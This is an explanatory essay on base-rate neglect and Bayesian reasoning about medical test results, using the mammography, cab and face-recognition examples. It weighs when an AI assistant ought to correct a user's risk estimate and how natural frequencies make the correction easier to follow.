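# Should AI assistants correct users who ignore base rates when explaining risk?

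## Base rates, test accuracy and the case for correcting people

People who test positive for an illness often mistake the test's accuracy for their own chance of being ill. Suppose a forty-year-old woman tells an AI assistant that screening mammography detects 80% of breast cancers, so her positive result means she has an 80% chance of cancer, and asks what will happen at her follow-up appointment. On the textbook figures, her chance is nearer 8%. Her estimate is too high mostly because it ignores how rare breast cancer is among women her age who go for routine screening. Psychologists call ignoring or underweighting that rate base-rate neglect, and they have run experiments on it since the early 1970s. Whether the assistant should correct her is a separate question, because she asked only about the appointment.

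The *base rate* of a condition is how common it is in the relevant group before any test result is known. Doctors also call it the prevalence, and statisticians the prior probability. A *conditional probability*, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given that B is true. Two conditional probabilities describe how well a test performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive, or P(positive | ill). The *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the condition who test positive, or P(positive | not ill). Medical papers often give the specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

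The woman wants to know the *positive predictive value*, the share of people with a positive test who have the condition, or P(ill | positive). Sensitivity also counts the people who are ill and test positive, but as a share of everyone who is ill rather than everyone who tests positive. When a condition is rare, far more people can test positive than are ill, so the positive predictive value can be low even when sensitivity is high.

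### Bayes' rule and the mammography problem

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the two test figures to give the positive predictive value:

P(ill | positive) = P(ill) × P(positive | ill) ÷ [P(ill) × P(positive | ill) + P(not ill) × P(positive | not ill)]

The top of the fraction is the share of people screened who are ill and test positive, and the bottom is the share who test positive, whether or not they are ill.

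Researchers usually illustrate the rule with the mammography problem. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) gave the problem its familiar wording, adapting it from *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982). Eddy's own case was a woman with a breast mass whose doctor was deciding whether to do a biopsy. In the familiar version, a forty-year-old woman has a positive mammogram in routine screening. The base rate of breast cancer in her group is 1%, and the mammogram has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. The task is to find the probability that she has breast cancer.

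Women who are ill and test positive make up 1% × 80% = 0.8% of those screened. Women who are healthy and test positive make up 99% × 9.6%, or about 9.5%. Positive results therefore come to about 10.3% of the total, and 0.8 divided by 10.3 is about 7.8%. (The sum is easier to follow in whole numbers of women than in percentages, a finding with a literature of its own.)

The rule can also be written in terms of odds, which shows how much the test contributed. The sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate is the *likelihood ratio*, here 80 ÷ 9.6, or about 8.3. A positive test multiplies the odds of illness by that factor. The woman's odds were 1 to 99 before the mammogram and are 8.3 to 99 after it, which again is 7.8%. The result was informative, since her chance of cancer is now almost eight times what it was, but that chance is still small because it started at 1%. Her figure of 80%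 would be right for this test only if the base rate in her group were about 32%.

A test's positive predictive value can vary widely with the base rate. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites an example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, about a rapid coronavirus test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Its positive predictive value is 2.0% when 5 people in 10,000 are infected and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 are. In the second case, someone who mistook the sensitivity for the predictive value would be nearly right.

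Doctors do badly on these problems too. Of 100 physicians whose answers Eddy reported, 95 put the probability of cancer between 70% and 80%, roughly ten times too high. A columnist for the Association for Psychological Science remarked that they should not have needed to calculate, since researchers had published plenty about mammography and only about one woman in ten with a positive screening result has cancer. It isn't clear that doctors have improved since. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems, all in percentages, to 30 German physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants answered incorrectly.

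### Where the idea came from

In 1955 the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen warned that clinicians judged diagnostic signs by how often they picked up a disorder and forgot how rare the disorder was. Experiments on this error began with *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973). In one study, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Half had learned that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the other half that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have differed between the groups by a factor of more than five, but the average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

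The same participants used the base rate correctly when they had no other information. When asked about a man drawn at random, with no description, they answered 30% or 70%, depending on the pool. That question came last, after the sketches. One sketch described "Dick", a married man of thirty, able and well liked, and Kahneman and Tversky had written it to carry no information about his job. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, so even an uninformative description led participants to ignore the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, here by how much Dick sounds like an engineer, which doesn't depend on the share of engineers in the pool.

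Resemblance does not fully explain the error, because people also make it when there is no person to compare with a stereotype. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) describes a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Green. The probability that it was Green is 41%. Of the 52 people who answered, 36% said 80%, which was also the median answer, and only about one in ten gave an answer close to 41%.

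Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore base rates because they think they should. The witness saw the cab in question, while the make-up of the city's fleet seems like background. When she rewrote the problem so that both pieces of information seemed equally relevant, the answers varied more and the median moved close to the correct one. So someone who considers the base rate irrelevant needs an explanation of why it matters, rather than the reminder that would be enough for someone who had forgotten it.

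*Base-rate neglect* means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. In the extreme case, a person ignores the base rate altogether. Researchers still dispute how general the error is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage objected that experimenters had nearly always presented their figures as percentages or probabilities, a format that in their view makes the task needlessly hard.

### Two routes to 80%

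The woman with the mammogram may have confused two conditional probabilities rather than neglected a base rate in this sense. She knows P(positive | ill) and may have mistaken it for P(ill | positive), which she wants to know. Psychologists call this the *inverse fallacy*. It produces a similar wrong answer to base-rate neglect, and in the cab problem both mistakes produce 80%, so you can't tell from that answer which one someone made.

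Mandel (2014) points out in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* that the two mistakes lead to slightly different answers in the mammography problem. Someone who ignored the base rate but used everything else correctly would treat illness and health as equally likely before the test and compute 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.096), or about 89%, while someone who committed the inverse fallacy would say 80%.

| Problem | Correct answer | Base rate ignored | Inverse fallacy |
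|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 7.8% | 89% | 80% |
| Cab | 41% | 80% | 80% |

Eddy's physicians answered between 70% and 80%, which fits the inverse fallacy better. The woman's message fits it better too. She never mentions a false-positive rate, which she would have needed to calculate 89%. She has read a figure about the test as her own risk.

The two errors still overlap. Dawes, Mirels and colleagues (1993) observed in *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* that anyone who equates the two probabilities has ignored the base rate. But the two errors don't explain every wrong estimate. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) tested radiologists on the output of software that flags suspicious scans, and neither error fully accounted for their answers. Their estimates changed with the base rate, which would not have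 happened if they had ignored it entirely.

An assistant that says "Breast cancer is rare at your age" supplies the missing base rate but doesn't correct the user's misreading of the 80%. The user may well wonder why the disease's rarity matters if the test is right 80% of the time. To correct the inverse fallacy, the assistant has to explain that 80% is the share of women with cancer who test positive, and that most women who test positive do not have cancer. A good correction probably needs both the base rate and this explanation, along with the false positives that connect them.

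### What an assistant can do

The woman asked about her follow-up appointment. An assistant has roughly three ways to reply.

The assistant can answer only what she asked, describing the appointment without mentioning the 80%. That reply contains nothing false. But if she asks, "With an 80% chance of cancer, should I tell my employer now?", her question has a *false presupposition*, a false claim that it takes for granted. Advising her as though the 80% were true is called *accommodation*.

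The assistant can also include the positive predictive value without comment. The reply describes the appointment and adds that, among women of her age with a positive screening mammogram, about 8% have breast cancer. This gives her the number she needs without telling her she was wrong. But she now has two figures, 80% and 8%, and no explanation of how they fit together. If Bar-Hillel is right about relevance, she may well decide that the 8% is about women in general and the 80% is about her, because her own mammogram came back positive. That is a guess based on an experiment about cabs, but it is a reason not to assume that seeing the right figure will be enough to correct her mistake.

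The remaining option is to tell the woman with the mammogram that she has misunderstood the 80% and explain why. This is an *unrequested correction*, telling a user that a belief is mistaken when the user did not ask whether it was. Hefter and colleagues recommend something close to this for medical students. They suggest stating the common misconception, contradicting it openly, explaining the effects of prevalence and false positives, and finishing with a worked example. They proposed this as a next step and did not test it in their study. Also, unlike the students, the woman has not signed up to be taught.

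An assistant that corrects her, rather than just supplying the figure, makes a claim about her reasoning as well as about mammograms, and it can be wrong about either. Her doctor may have given her the 80% after an examination she has not mentioned.

### The argument for correction

The case for an unrequested correction has five premises, which the following sections examine in turn.

1. The user is mistaken.
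2. The point can be explained so that people grasp it.
3. The model gets the point right itself and says it clearly.
4. The model can tell which users are mistaken.
5. Telling them respects them.

If all five hold, the assistant should tell the woman that her inference is mistaken, even though she did not ask. The argument also assumes that the mistake matters enough to mention. That seems easy to accept here, since she believes her risk is ten times what it is and may make decisions based on that belief. It would be harder to accept if someone made a similar mistake in a pub quiz.

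A user who answers 80% to the textbook problem seems clearly mistaken, because the problem gives every figure. A real user's base rate isn't given, and it may be higher than the textbook's because she has found a lump or because her mother and sister have had the disease. For some of these users, 80% may be about right.

The explanation has to overcome the feeling that base rates are irrelevant, and some early evidence suggests that a good argument is not enough. Bar-Hillel describes an experiment by Don Lyon and Paul Slovic, who showed people three reasoned statements about a problem of this type: that only the base rate mattered, that only the specific evidence mattered, and that both did. Half the participants chose the specific evidence alone, even though the correct argument was in front of them. They had to choose between competing arguments, though, and nobody explained the numbers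 to them. Later researchers have had more success by changing how they present the figures.

A model can easily work out 7.8% from three given percentages, but the woman supplied only one. Her message leaves out the base rate, as did a problem that the psychologist Max Hammerton set in 1973. According to Bar-Hillel, his participants showed no sign of noticing the omission. An assistant has to notice it, choose a base rate for a group she belongs to, find a false-positive rate for the test she had, and explain the result in words that a frightened person can use. Telling her "only 8%" could mislead her in the other direction if she takes it as permission to skip the appointment.

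An assistant can't easily tell who is mistaken from how certain they sound or whether they have medical training. Hefter and colleagues had participants rate their certainty after each answer from 0 to 4, and counted the rating as positive when the answer was right and negative when it was wrong. The average was below zero for both physicians and students, so confidence in wrong answers outweighed confidence in right ones, though, as they note, this doesn't mean every wrong answer was a confident one. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, but with only 30 physicians the study could easily have missed a modest difference. On this evidence, an assistant has little reason to withhold a correction just because a user sounds certain or mentions a medical degree.

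No experiment on reasoning can settle the premise about respect. Leaving an adult with a false belief about her own body may seem to treat her as unable to cope with the truth. But someone could also object that she asked a practical question and got a statistics lesson, and that deciding for her what she needs to hear is *paternalism*, interfering with or overriding a person's own judgement for that person's good. People disagree about whether giving someone true information can ever count as paternalism.

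Instead of correcting users, an assistant could take the milder course of giving the positive predictive value, without comment, to everyone who reports a positive screening test. It would not need to work out who has misunderstood, and users who already knew the figure would lose a few seconds. It would still have to get the figure right for the person asking. Doubts about whether a model can spot a mistaken user are therefore a much stronger objection to telling users they are wrong than to giving them the number.

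## When ignoring a base rate is a mistake and when it is not

The 8% figure holds for a forty-year-old woman with no symptoms who went for a routine mammogram. If she went because she had found a lump, the 1% base rate doesn't apply to her, and an assistant that corrected her 80% to 8% would replace a doubtful number with a worse one. Textbook problems are written to avoid this difficulty. A classic one, reproduced in the essay *So You Think You're a Bayesian?*, concerns a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. It asks for the chance that someone who tests positive is ill, assuming you know nothing about the person's symptoms or signs. The answer, about 2%, depends on that assumption. People who ask an assistant about their own results usually do know something about their symptoms, whether or not they mention it.

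### Choosing the reference class

The *reference class* is the group whose base rate someone applies to a person. Everyone belongs to many groups. The woman with the mammogram is a forty-year-old, and she may also be a woman with a lump, the daughter of a breast cancer patient, or someone whose last scan looked odd. Cancer is more common in some of these groups than in others, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

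In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, a 1996 commentary, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recalls driving to the US consulate in Frankfurt for the HIV test that his green card application required. He knew that about 0.02% of German men had the virus, and that the test had a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A positive result would therefore have meant about a 4% chance that he was infected. But he belonged to several groups and wondered which one to take the base rate from. The same result would mean a 67% chance for a man from a group in which 1% are infected, and a 0.4% chance for a man from a group in which 0.002% are.

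The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible advice, but as the class narrows, its members become more like the patient and there are fewer of them to count. Mandel notes that the ideal base rate would come from people exactly like her, and there are none. He suggests that she start from the figure for women her age and adjust it for what else she knows about herself. Two people with the same information could choose different starting figures and both reason correctly from there. Mandel also suspects that when people adjust, they give too little weight to the factors that raise their own risk.

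An assistant can't look up a single base rate for a user, because the rate depends on which group it chooses. It needs to know something about the user before it can choose one.

### The same mammogram with other base rates

*Likelihood of breast cancer among women presenting with breast-related symptoms* (van Ieperen, van de Laar and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,073 episodes of care from Dutch general practices. About 9% of the women who reported a lump had cancer. There was no cancer among 588 episodes of breast pain with no other symptom, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. In British general practice, the share of women with a lump who have cancer rises from roughly 5% of those in their forties to nearly half of those over seventy.

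A positive result on the textbook mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.33, whatever the odds were before the test. With a base rate of 20%, the odds start at 1 to 4 and become 8.33 to 4, which is a 68% chance of cancer. The table applies the same multiplication to other women.

| Who had the mammogram | Base rate | Chance of cancer after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with breast pain only (highest plausible rate) | 0.5% | 4% |
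| Woman of forty at routine screening | 1% | 8% |
| The same woman, if family history doubles her risk | 2% | 15% |
| Woman in her forties with a lump | 4.8% | 30% |
| Woman with a lump, all ages, Dutch practices | 9% | 45% |
| Hypothetical higher-risk group | 20% | 68% |
| Group for which "80%" is correct | 32% | 80% |
| Woman over seventy with a lump | 48% | 88% |

A family history alone does not come close to justifying the user's 80%. A lump at forty doesn't either, although telling a user 30% is very different from telling them 8%. A symptom doesn't always raise the base rate, as the women with breast pain show.

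In some real groups, the share of women with breast cancer does reach 32%. *Clinical outcomes of screening and diagnostic mammography* reports that in a health system with limited resources, 131 of 371 women referred for diagnostic mammography (35%) had breast cancer. More than half of the 371 had noticed a mass or swelling. For a woman among the 371, a positive result on the textbook mammogram would mean an 82% chance of cancer.

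A low false-positive rate, like a high base rate, can make a positive result more likely to be correct. In *Diagnostic Performance and Geographic Variation in Mammography Services*, an audit from southern Jordan, 31 of 42 women with positive mammograms (about 74%) had cancer, although cancer was fairly uncommon among the women examined. Fewer than 3% of the healthy women had tested positive, compared with 9.6% in the textbook example. "Positive" also covers different findings, from a blurred area that the radiologist wants to picture again to something that looks like a tumour.

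Suppose a woman from a high-risk group writes that the test detects 80% of cancers, so her chance of having cancer is 80%. She has committed the inverse fallacy, but her number is about right. Explaining the fallacy would not change any decision she has to make, and an assistant that told her 8% instead could do real harm.

This is why an assistant should ask why the user had the test before it corrects her. It mainly needs to know whether the test was routine screening or whether she or her doctor had noticed something, though the findings in the report and any earlier scans also matter. If she would rather not discuss this, the assistant can make the correction conditional, saying that the chance is about 8% for a woman of forty who had no symptoms and went for routine screening, and higher if a lump led to the scan. An assistant that does neither may reject a true premise, an error researchers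 have found in language models.

If the woman has now had two positive mammograms, the second counts as much as the first only if errors on the two scans are independent. In that case, her odds of cancer can be multiplied by 8.33 twice, which raises her chance from 1% to 41%. But a harmless cyst that looked suspicious in March will probably look suspicious in April, and then the second result adds little. *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty* describes two studies in which participants judged the chance of cancer after one or two positive mammograms. Their answers depended on what they believed had caused the results, and they treated false positives with no apparent cause as random. Their concern with causes was useful here, because you can't tell from the percentages alone whether an error will repeat.

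### Why the test's own figures change between groups

All the rows of the table use the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, as textbooks usually encourage. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article, tells readers to treat both figures as stable for all practical purposes, and mentions only in a parenthesis that they can vary with prevalence. But sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* objects that the usual definition doesn't specify whether these are the people in one study, in one country, or everywhere. This matters because a disease can be more severe in one population than in another, and severe cases are often easier to detect.

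Doctors call this variation the *spectrum effect*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain it in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* using conditions such as diabetes, which doctors diagnose by applying a cutoff to a continuous measurement. A small measurement error can put someone near the cutoff on the wrong side of it, but won't misclassify someone far from it. So a test's error rates depend on how many people in the group are near the cutoff. In one of their simulations, the likelihood ratio changed tenfold as the disease became more or less common. A test developed on high-risk patients will typically miss more cases and raise fewer false alarms in a low-risk population.

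They give the example of a family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection, in a practice where 10% of patients with the relevant symptoms have one. The first study he finds compared hospital patients who were clearly infected with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. With those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. The second study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%, which lowers the chance of infection after a positive result to 50%. The doctor uses the correct base rate in both calculations. An assistant that searches for "the accuracy" of a test could easily use the first study's figures.

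Mammography shows the same thing with real patients. *Mammographic Assessment of a Geographically Defined Population at a Mastology Referral Hospital* separates 6,795 screening mammograms at a hospital in São Paulo from 713 diagnostic ones. In the screening group, 22 of the 126 women with positive results had cancer (17%), compared with 44 of 81 in the diagnostic group (54%). Much of that gap comes from the base rates, which were 0.4% for screening and 6.5% for diagnostic scans. But the false-positive rates also differed, at 1.5% and 5.5%. Sensitivity was 88% and 96%, although the scans missed so few cancers in either group that this difference may be due to chance.

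In these counts, a positive screening scan multiplied the odds of cancer by about 57, while a positive diagnostic scan multiplied them by only about 17. Someone who followed the textbook method, combining the correct base rate for the diagnostic group with test figures from screening, would have predicted that 80% of the group's positive results were cancer. The true share was 54%.

If other hospitals resemble this one, the probabilities in the lower rows of the table are too high, because they apply a screening test's likelihood ratio to women with symptoms. The choice of base rate still matters more, since it moves the answer from 8% to 80% or higher, while the spectrum effect in São Paulo accounts for an error of about 26 percentage points. An assistant should therefore give a real woman a rough figure or a range, not one as precise as 7.8%.

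### Is base-rate neglect a fallacy?

Psychologists and philosophers have argued for more than forty years about whether the people in these experiments were making a mistake. Koehler (1996) made the broadest attack on the view that they were, in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*. He argued on both factual and normative grounds that "we have been oversold on the base rate fallacy".

Koehler's factual complaint was that people almost always use base rates to some degree. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the rates are reliable, and when the problem is easy to frame in terms of frequencies. Even in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with engineers and lawyers, the two groups given different base rates made slightly different estimates on average. Koehler's finding is a good reason to stop saying that people *ignore* base rates, but it does not show that they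 give them enough weight.

His normative complaint matters more for an assistant. He argued that few real decisions fit the textbook model closely enough to have one right answer, and that nobody should use Bayes' theorem to judge people wrong without checking its assumptions and finding out what those people are trying to do. He added that people can sometimes safely ignore a base rate because their other information already contains it. This might apply to the woman with the mammogram. If her doctor examined her, looked at the scan and told her she had an 80% chance of cancer, that figure should already reflect how rare cancer is at her age. An assistant that lowered it would count the base rate twice.

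Several commentaries appeared alongside Koehler's article. *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996) separates two questions that researchers often confuse: why people make logical mistakes about probability, and why they don't use base rates the way experimenters do. The second may often happen because participants have a different reference class in mind. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) argues that base rates are easy to tell apart from details about the case in the laboratory, but that the distinction may blur elsewhere, in which case the fallacy may not even be defined. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) accepts much of Koehler's critique but argues that he overstated it, and that researchers should keep both the laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. Koehler maintained his critique in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base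 rate research* (1997), arguing that psychologists should stop testing people against the hypothesis that they use base rates as Bayes' rule prescribes.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had gone further in 1981. He asked readers to imagine having one of two diseases, A or B, where A is nineteen times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time in patients with either disease indicates B. By Bayes' rule, the chance of B is 4 in 23, or 17%. Cohen thought a patient who therefore chose the treatment for A would be irrational. He argued that the 80% is the relevant figure for a patient, who cares about her own case, even though a hospital administrator might want the best success rate over many patients.

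Cohen's advice is hard to accept once you count the patients. Of 100 people in this position, 95 have A and 5 have B. The test result is B for 19 of the first group and 4 of the second. If all 23 consider only their own case and follow Cohen's advice, 19 of them get the wrong treatment. A related point of Cohen's is stronger. He stipulated that A was more common for demographic reasons, and a patient may have grounds for thinking that those reasons don't apply to her. But she would then still need a base rate, taken from a different reference class.

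Gigerenzer's *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) objects to the norm on different grounds, arguing that most so-called errors of this kind do not violate probability theory. Statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency do not assign probabilities to single events, so on their view there is no correct probability that this particular woman has cancer. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people do regard such statements as true or false. For example, whatever a patient's chance of survival, she is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Their reply seems right here, because the woman asked about her own body, and if single cases have no probabilities, the assistant's 8% is no more correct than her 80%.

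Other researchers accept the Bayesian answer but dispute the usual explanation of why people miss it. Macchi (1995), in *Pragmatic Aspects of the Base-Rate Fallacy*, proposed that the wording of the problems leads people to misunderstand the question or the figures. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum argued in 2007 that people reason from a mental model of what causes what, and that they can't fit a false-positive rate into that model without a cause for the false positives. They supplied a cause by explaining that harmless cysts can also produce a positive mammogram. One version of their problem replaced the statement that 15% of healthy women test positive with the statement that 30% of women have a cyst and half of those test positive. Participants who were told about the cysts neglected the base rate less often, though later experimenters have not always reproduced this result.

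Nobody in this last group defends 80% as the right answer for a woman at routine screening. Krynski and Tenenbaum's result is relevant to how to correct her, since "harmless cysts can look like this too" may make more sense to her than a percentage. Koehler's objection is the strongest argument that she may not be mistaken, but an assistant can address it by asking what she assumed, whereas a researcher marking questionnaires has to guess.

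### Giving new evidence too little weight

Before the 1970s, psychologists worried about the opposite error. Ward Edwards and others gave people problems about two bags of poker chips. In one bag 70% of the chips are red, and in the other 70% are blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The chance that it is the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically say between 70% and 80%. They change their minds in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires, which Edwards called *conservatism*.

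Mandel and a colleague found something similar in a medical task. In each of 28 problems, participants saw 20 patients one after another, learned whether each had a virus and whether each was ill, and then judged how likely someone with the virus was to be ill. They overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. They also gave weight to patients without the virus, who were irrelevant to the question. Mandel points out that the experiment could show both overestimates and underestimates only because its correct answers ranged from 0 to 100%. The mammography problem has a single correct answer, near the bottom of the scale, so it can reveal overestimates far more easily than underestimates.

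Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky suggested in 1992 that people sometimes overreact to evidence and sometimes underreact to it because they respond to how striking it is and pay too little attention to how reliable it is. People would then revise their beliefs too much when the evidence is vivid but unreliable, and too little when it is dull but reliable.

A user can make the conservative mistake about a mammogram. A forty-year-old woman with a lump and a positive result might write that breast cancer affects only one woman in a hundred at her age, so she will put off the biopsy until after the summer. She has used the base rate for all women her age rather than for those with a lump, and she has given the test almost no weight. Her chance of having cancer is probably closer to 30% than to 1%. An assistant designed only to supply missing base rates would not correct her, and might even agree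 with her.

### A face-recognition alarm

The same questions come up outside medicine. The encyclopedia article *Base rate fallacy* mentions a camera that identifies wanted criminals with 99% accuracy and scans 10,000 people a day. Suppose a shop uses one to spot known shoplifters, and its manager tells an AI assistant that the system is 99% certain about a customer and asks how to word a ban. If 10 of the day's 10,000 visitors are on the list, and the camera is right 99% of the time for both listed and unlisted people, it will flag about 10 people who are on the list and 100 who are not. The chance that a flagged customer is on the list is therefore 9%.

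That calculation assumes that the camera picked him out of everyone who walked in. If a guard had already spotted him and thought there was a 50% chance of a match, and the manager then ran the man's picture through the system to check, that 50% is the base rate and the alarm raises the probability to 99%. The manager's figure is then right, and a warning about false positives would be misplaced. So the assistant has to ask why the system checked this man, just as it has to ask why the woman had her mammogram.

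The 99% is also questionable. If the manufacturer measured it on clear photographs, it may not hold in a dim doorway. A false-positive rate for visitors in general will also be too low for a man who looks like someone on the list, since he may set off the alarm every time he comes in. If the manager adds that the camera has flagged him on three separate days, that is much weaker evidence than three independent alarms would be, just as a second mammogram of the same cyst adds little.

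## Natural frequencies and how much they help

If the woman with the mammogram had no symptoms and went for routine screening, an assistant can tell her that her chance of cancer is about 8%. It still has to explain why the figure is so low when the test detects 80% of cancers. The second premise of the argument for correction is that people can understand this explanation. The way of explaining it that psychologists have tested most is to replace the percentages with counts of people.

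Imagine 1,000 women aged 40 who go for routine screening. Ten of them have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So about 103 women test positive, and 8 of them, or 7.8%, have cancer. The woman's 80% is the share of women with cancer who test positive, 8 out of 10. But she doesn't know that she is one of those 10, and her result would look the same if she were one of the 95 without cancer.

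### What makes a frequency natural

*Natural frequencies* are counts from one population, real or imagined, split step by step so that each number is part of a larger one. The 8 women are among the 10, who are among the 1,000. The name comes from *natural sampling*, which means counting cases as they turn up. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe an old doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people in her lifetime. Eight had both a disease and a certain symptom, and 95 had only the symptom. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only those two numbers to judge how likely he is to have the disease.

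A researcher who tests mammograms on 100 women with cancer and 100 without it also gets counts, but she has chosen a sample in which half the women have cancer. About 80 of the women with cancer would test positive, as would about 10 of the others. Anyone who pooled those results would conclude that 80 of every 90 women with a positive mammogram, or 89%, have cancer, which is the same answer people reach by ignoring the base rate.

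Counts also stop being natural frequencies if each one starts from a new group. For example, it could be accurate to say that 10 in every 1,000 women have cancer, 80 in every 100 women with cancer test positive, and 96 in every 1,000 women without cancer test positive. But adding the 80 and the 96 is meaningless because they come from separate groups. Psychologists call such figures *normalised* because each is scaled to a round total that no longer reflects how many people are ill.

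Percentages are normalised in the same way, even when they describe groups of people, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that "80% of women with breast cancer" would be no easier to use than "a woman with breast cancer has an 80% probability". They gave 15 students at the University of Konstanz 72 tasks each, half in each wording. The students reasoned correctly in 60 of about 540 attempts with percentages of a group, and in 66 of about 540 with probabilities for one person.

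Telling the woman that her chance is "1 in 13" doesn't give her a natural frequency either. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, stress that a natural frequency is meaningful only alongside the other counts from the same population. "1 in 13" states her chance correctly, but she can't tell from it who the 13 are or how it relates to her 80%.

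### Why counts are easier

Natural frequencies help partly because they simplify the arithmetic. With percentages, Bayes' rule takes a subtraction, two multiplications, an addition and a division. With counts, you divide 8 by the sum of 8 and 95. You can also ignore the base rate, since the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare cancer is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage even call base-rate neglect "perfectly rational" for someone who has natural frequencies. In *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, Ayal and Beyth-Marom similarly relate performance to the number of mental steps and to how well the question matches the data.

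Fewer steps can't be the whole explanation, though. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also wrote versions of their problems with the multiplication already done. Readers learned that 10.3% of women test positive and that 0.8% both have cancer and test positive, so only one division remained. Students solved 28% of these versions, while the same students solved 46% of the problems that gave them counts, even though those required an addition as well as a division.

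Supporters of the *nested sets* account think counts help because they make it obvious which group is part of which. Readers can see that the 8 women are among the 10, but they can easily lose track of what 80% is a percentage of. On this view, any wording that makes the groups clear should help, with or without counts. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews studies that give this view some support. For example, Girotto and Gonzalez improved people's answers to problems in percentages by asking separately for the two parts of the ratio, which in this example are the women with cancer who test positive and all the women who test positive.

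Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation. Humans and other animals have always encountered events one at a time, and bumblebees and ducks forage as though they were keeping count. But percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that some of the mind's reasoning mechanisms evolved to take frequencies as input.

This is hard to test, because natural frequencies also save arithmetic and make the groups visible. But if people processed counts automatically, differences in how they think should not matter much. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer found in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* that such differences do predict who solves the problems. Gary Brase, who favours the evolutionary account, interprets such results differently, suggesting that people need those abilities to turn a written problem into something they can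 count.

An assistant can use natural frequencies without knowing which account is right. The nested sets account suggests naming the group each count comes from. "Of the 103 women with a positive result, 8 have cancer" is safer than "8 of them have cancer", because a reader could take "them" to mean all 1,000.

### How much they help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested 60 University of Salzburg students in their main experiment, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student worked the same 15 problems twice, a week apart, once with percentages and once with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. The researchers accepted an answer only if the number was right to within rounding and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems in the usual percentage format and 46% in natural frequencies. When the problems also included the total number of positive results,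 students solved 50% of those in natural frequencies.

Natural frequencies help doctors too. Hoffrage and colleagues describe a test for hidden blood in the stool, which doctors use to screen for colon cancer. The base rate was 0.3%, the sensitivity 50% and the false-positive rate 3%. In counts, 30 of 10,000 people have colon cancer, and 15 of those 30 test positive. About 300 people without cancer also test positive, so only about one positive result in 20 means cancer. Of 24 experienced physicians who saw the percentages, one came close to that answer, and the group's estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. Of another 24 who saw counts, 16 got it right. This may have been one of the easier problems, since Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians who saw counts were right 46% of the time over four diagnostic tasks.

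Of 160 gynaecologists, 21% interpreted a positive result correctly from percentages before a training session, and 87% did so from natural frequencies afterwards. The session changed what they knew as well as the format they worked in, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the format.

*Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015) gave 259 business students and 181 executives seven minutes to solve two problems. In one, a factory buys 30% of its material from supplier A and the rest from supplier B. Of A's material, 15% is defective, compared with 10% of B's, and the manager wants to know the probability that a defective item came from A. Expressed as counts, 115 of every 1,000 items are defective and 45 of those came from A, which gives 39%. Participants answered 19.7% of the problems correctly when the numbers were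 presented as percentages and 38.8% when they were presented as counts. Whether participants had heard of Bayes' rule made no difference to their accuracy.

Most of the wrong answers in that study were too low, unlike the estimates people give for mammograms. The base rates ranged from 20% to 60%, so the events weren't rare. An assistant that expects every user to overestimate would be wrong about many people who bring it a problem like the factory's.

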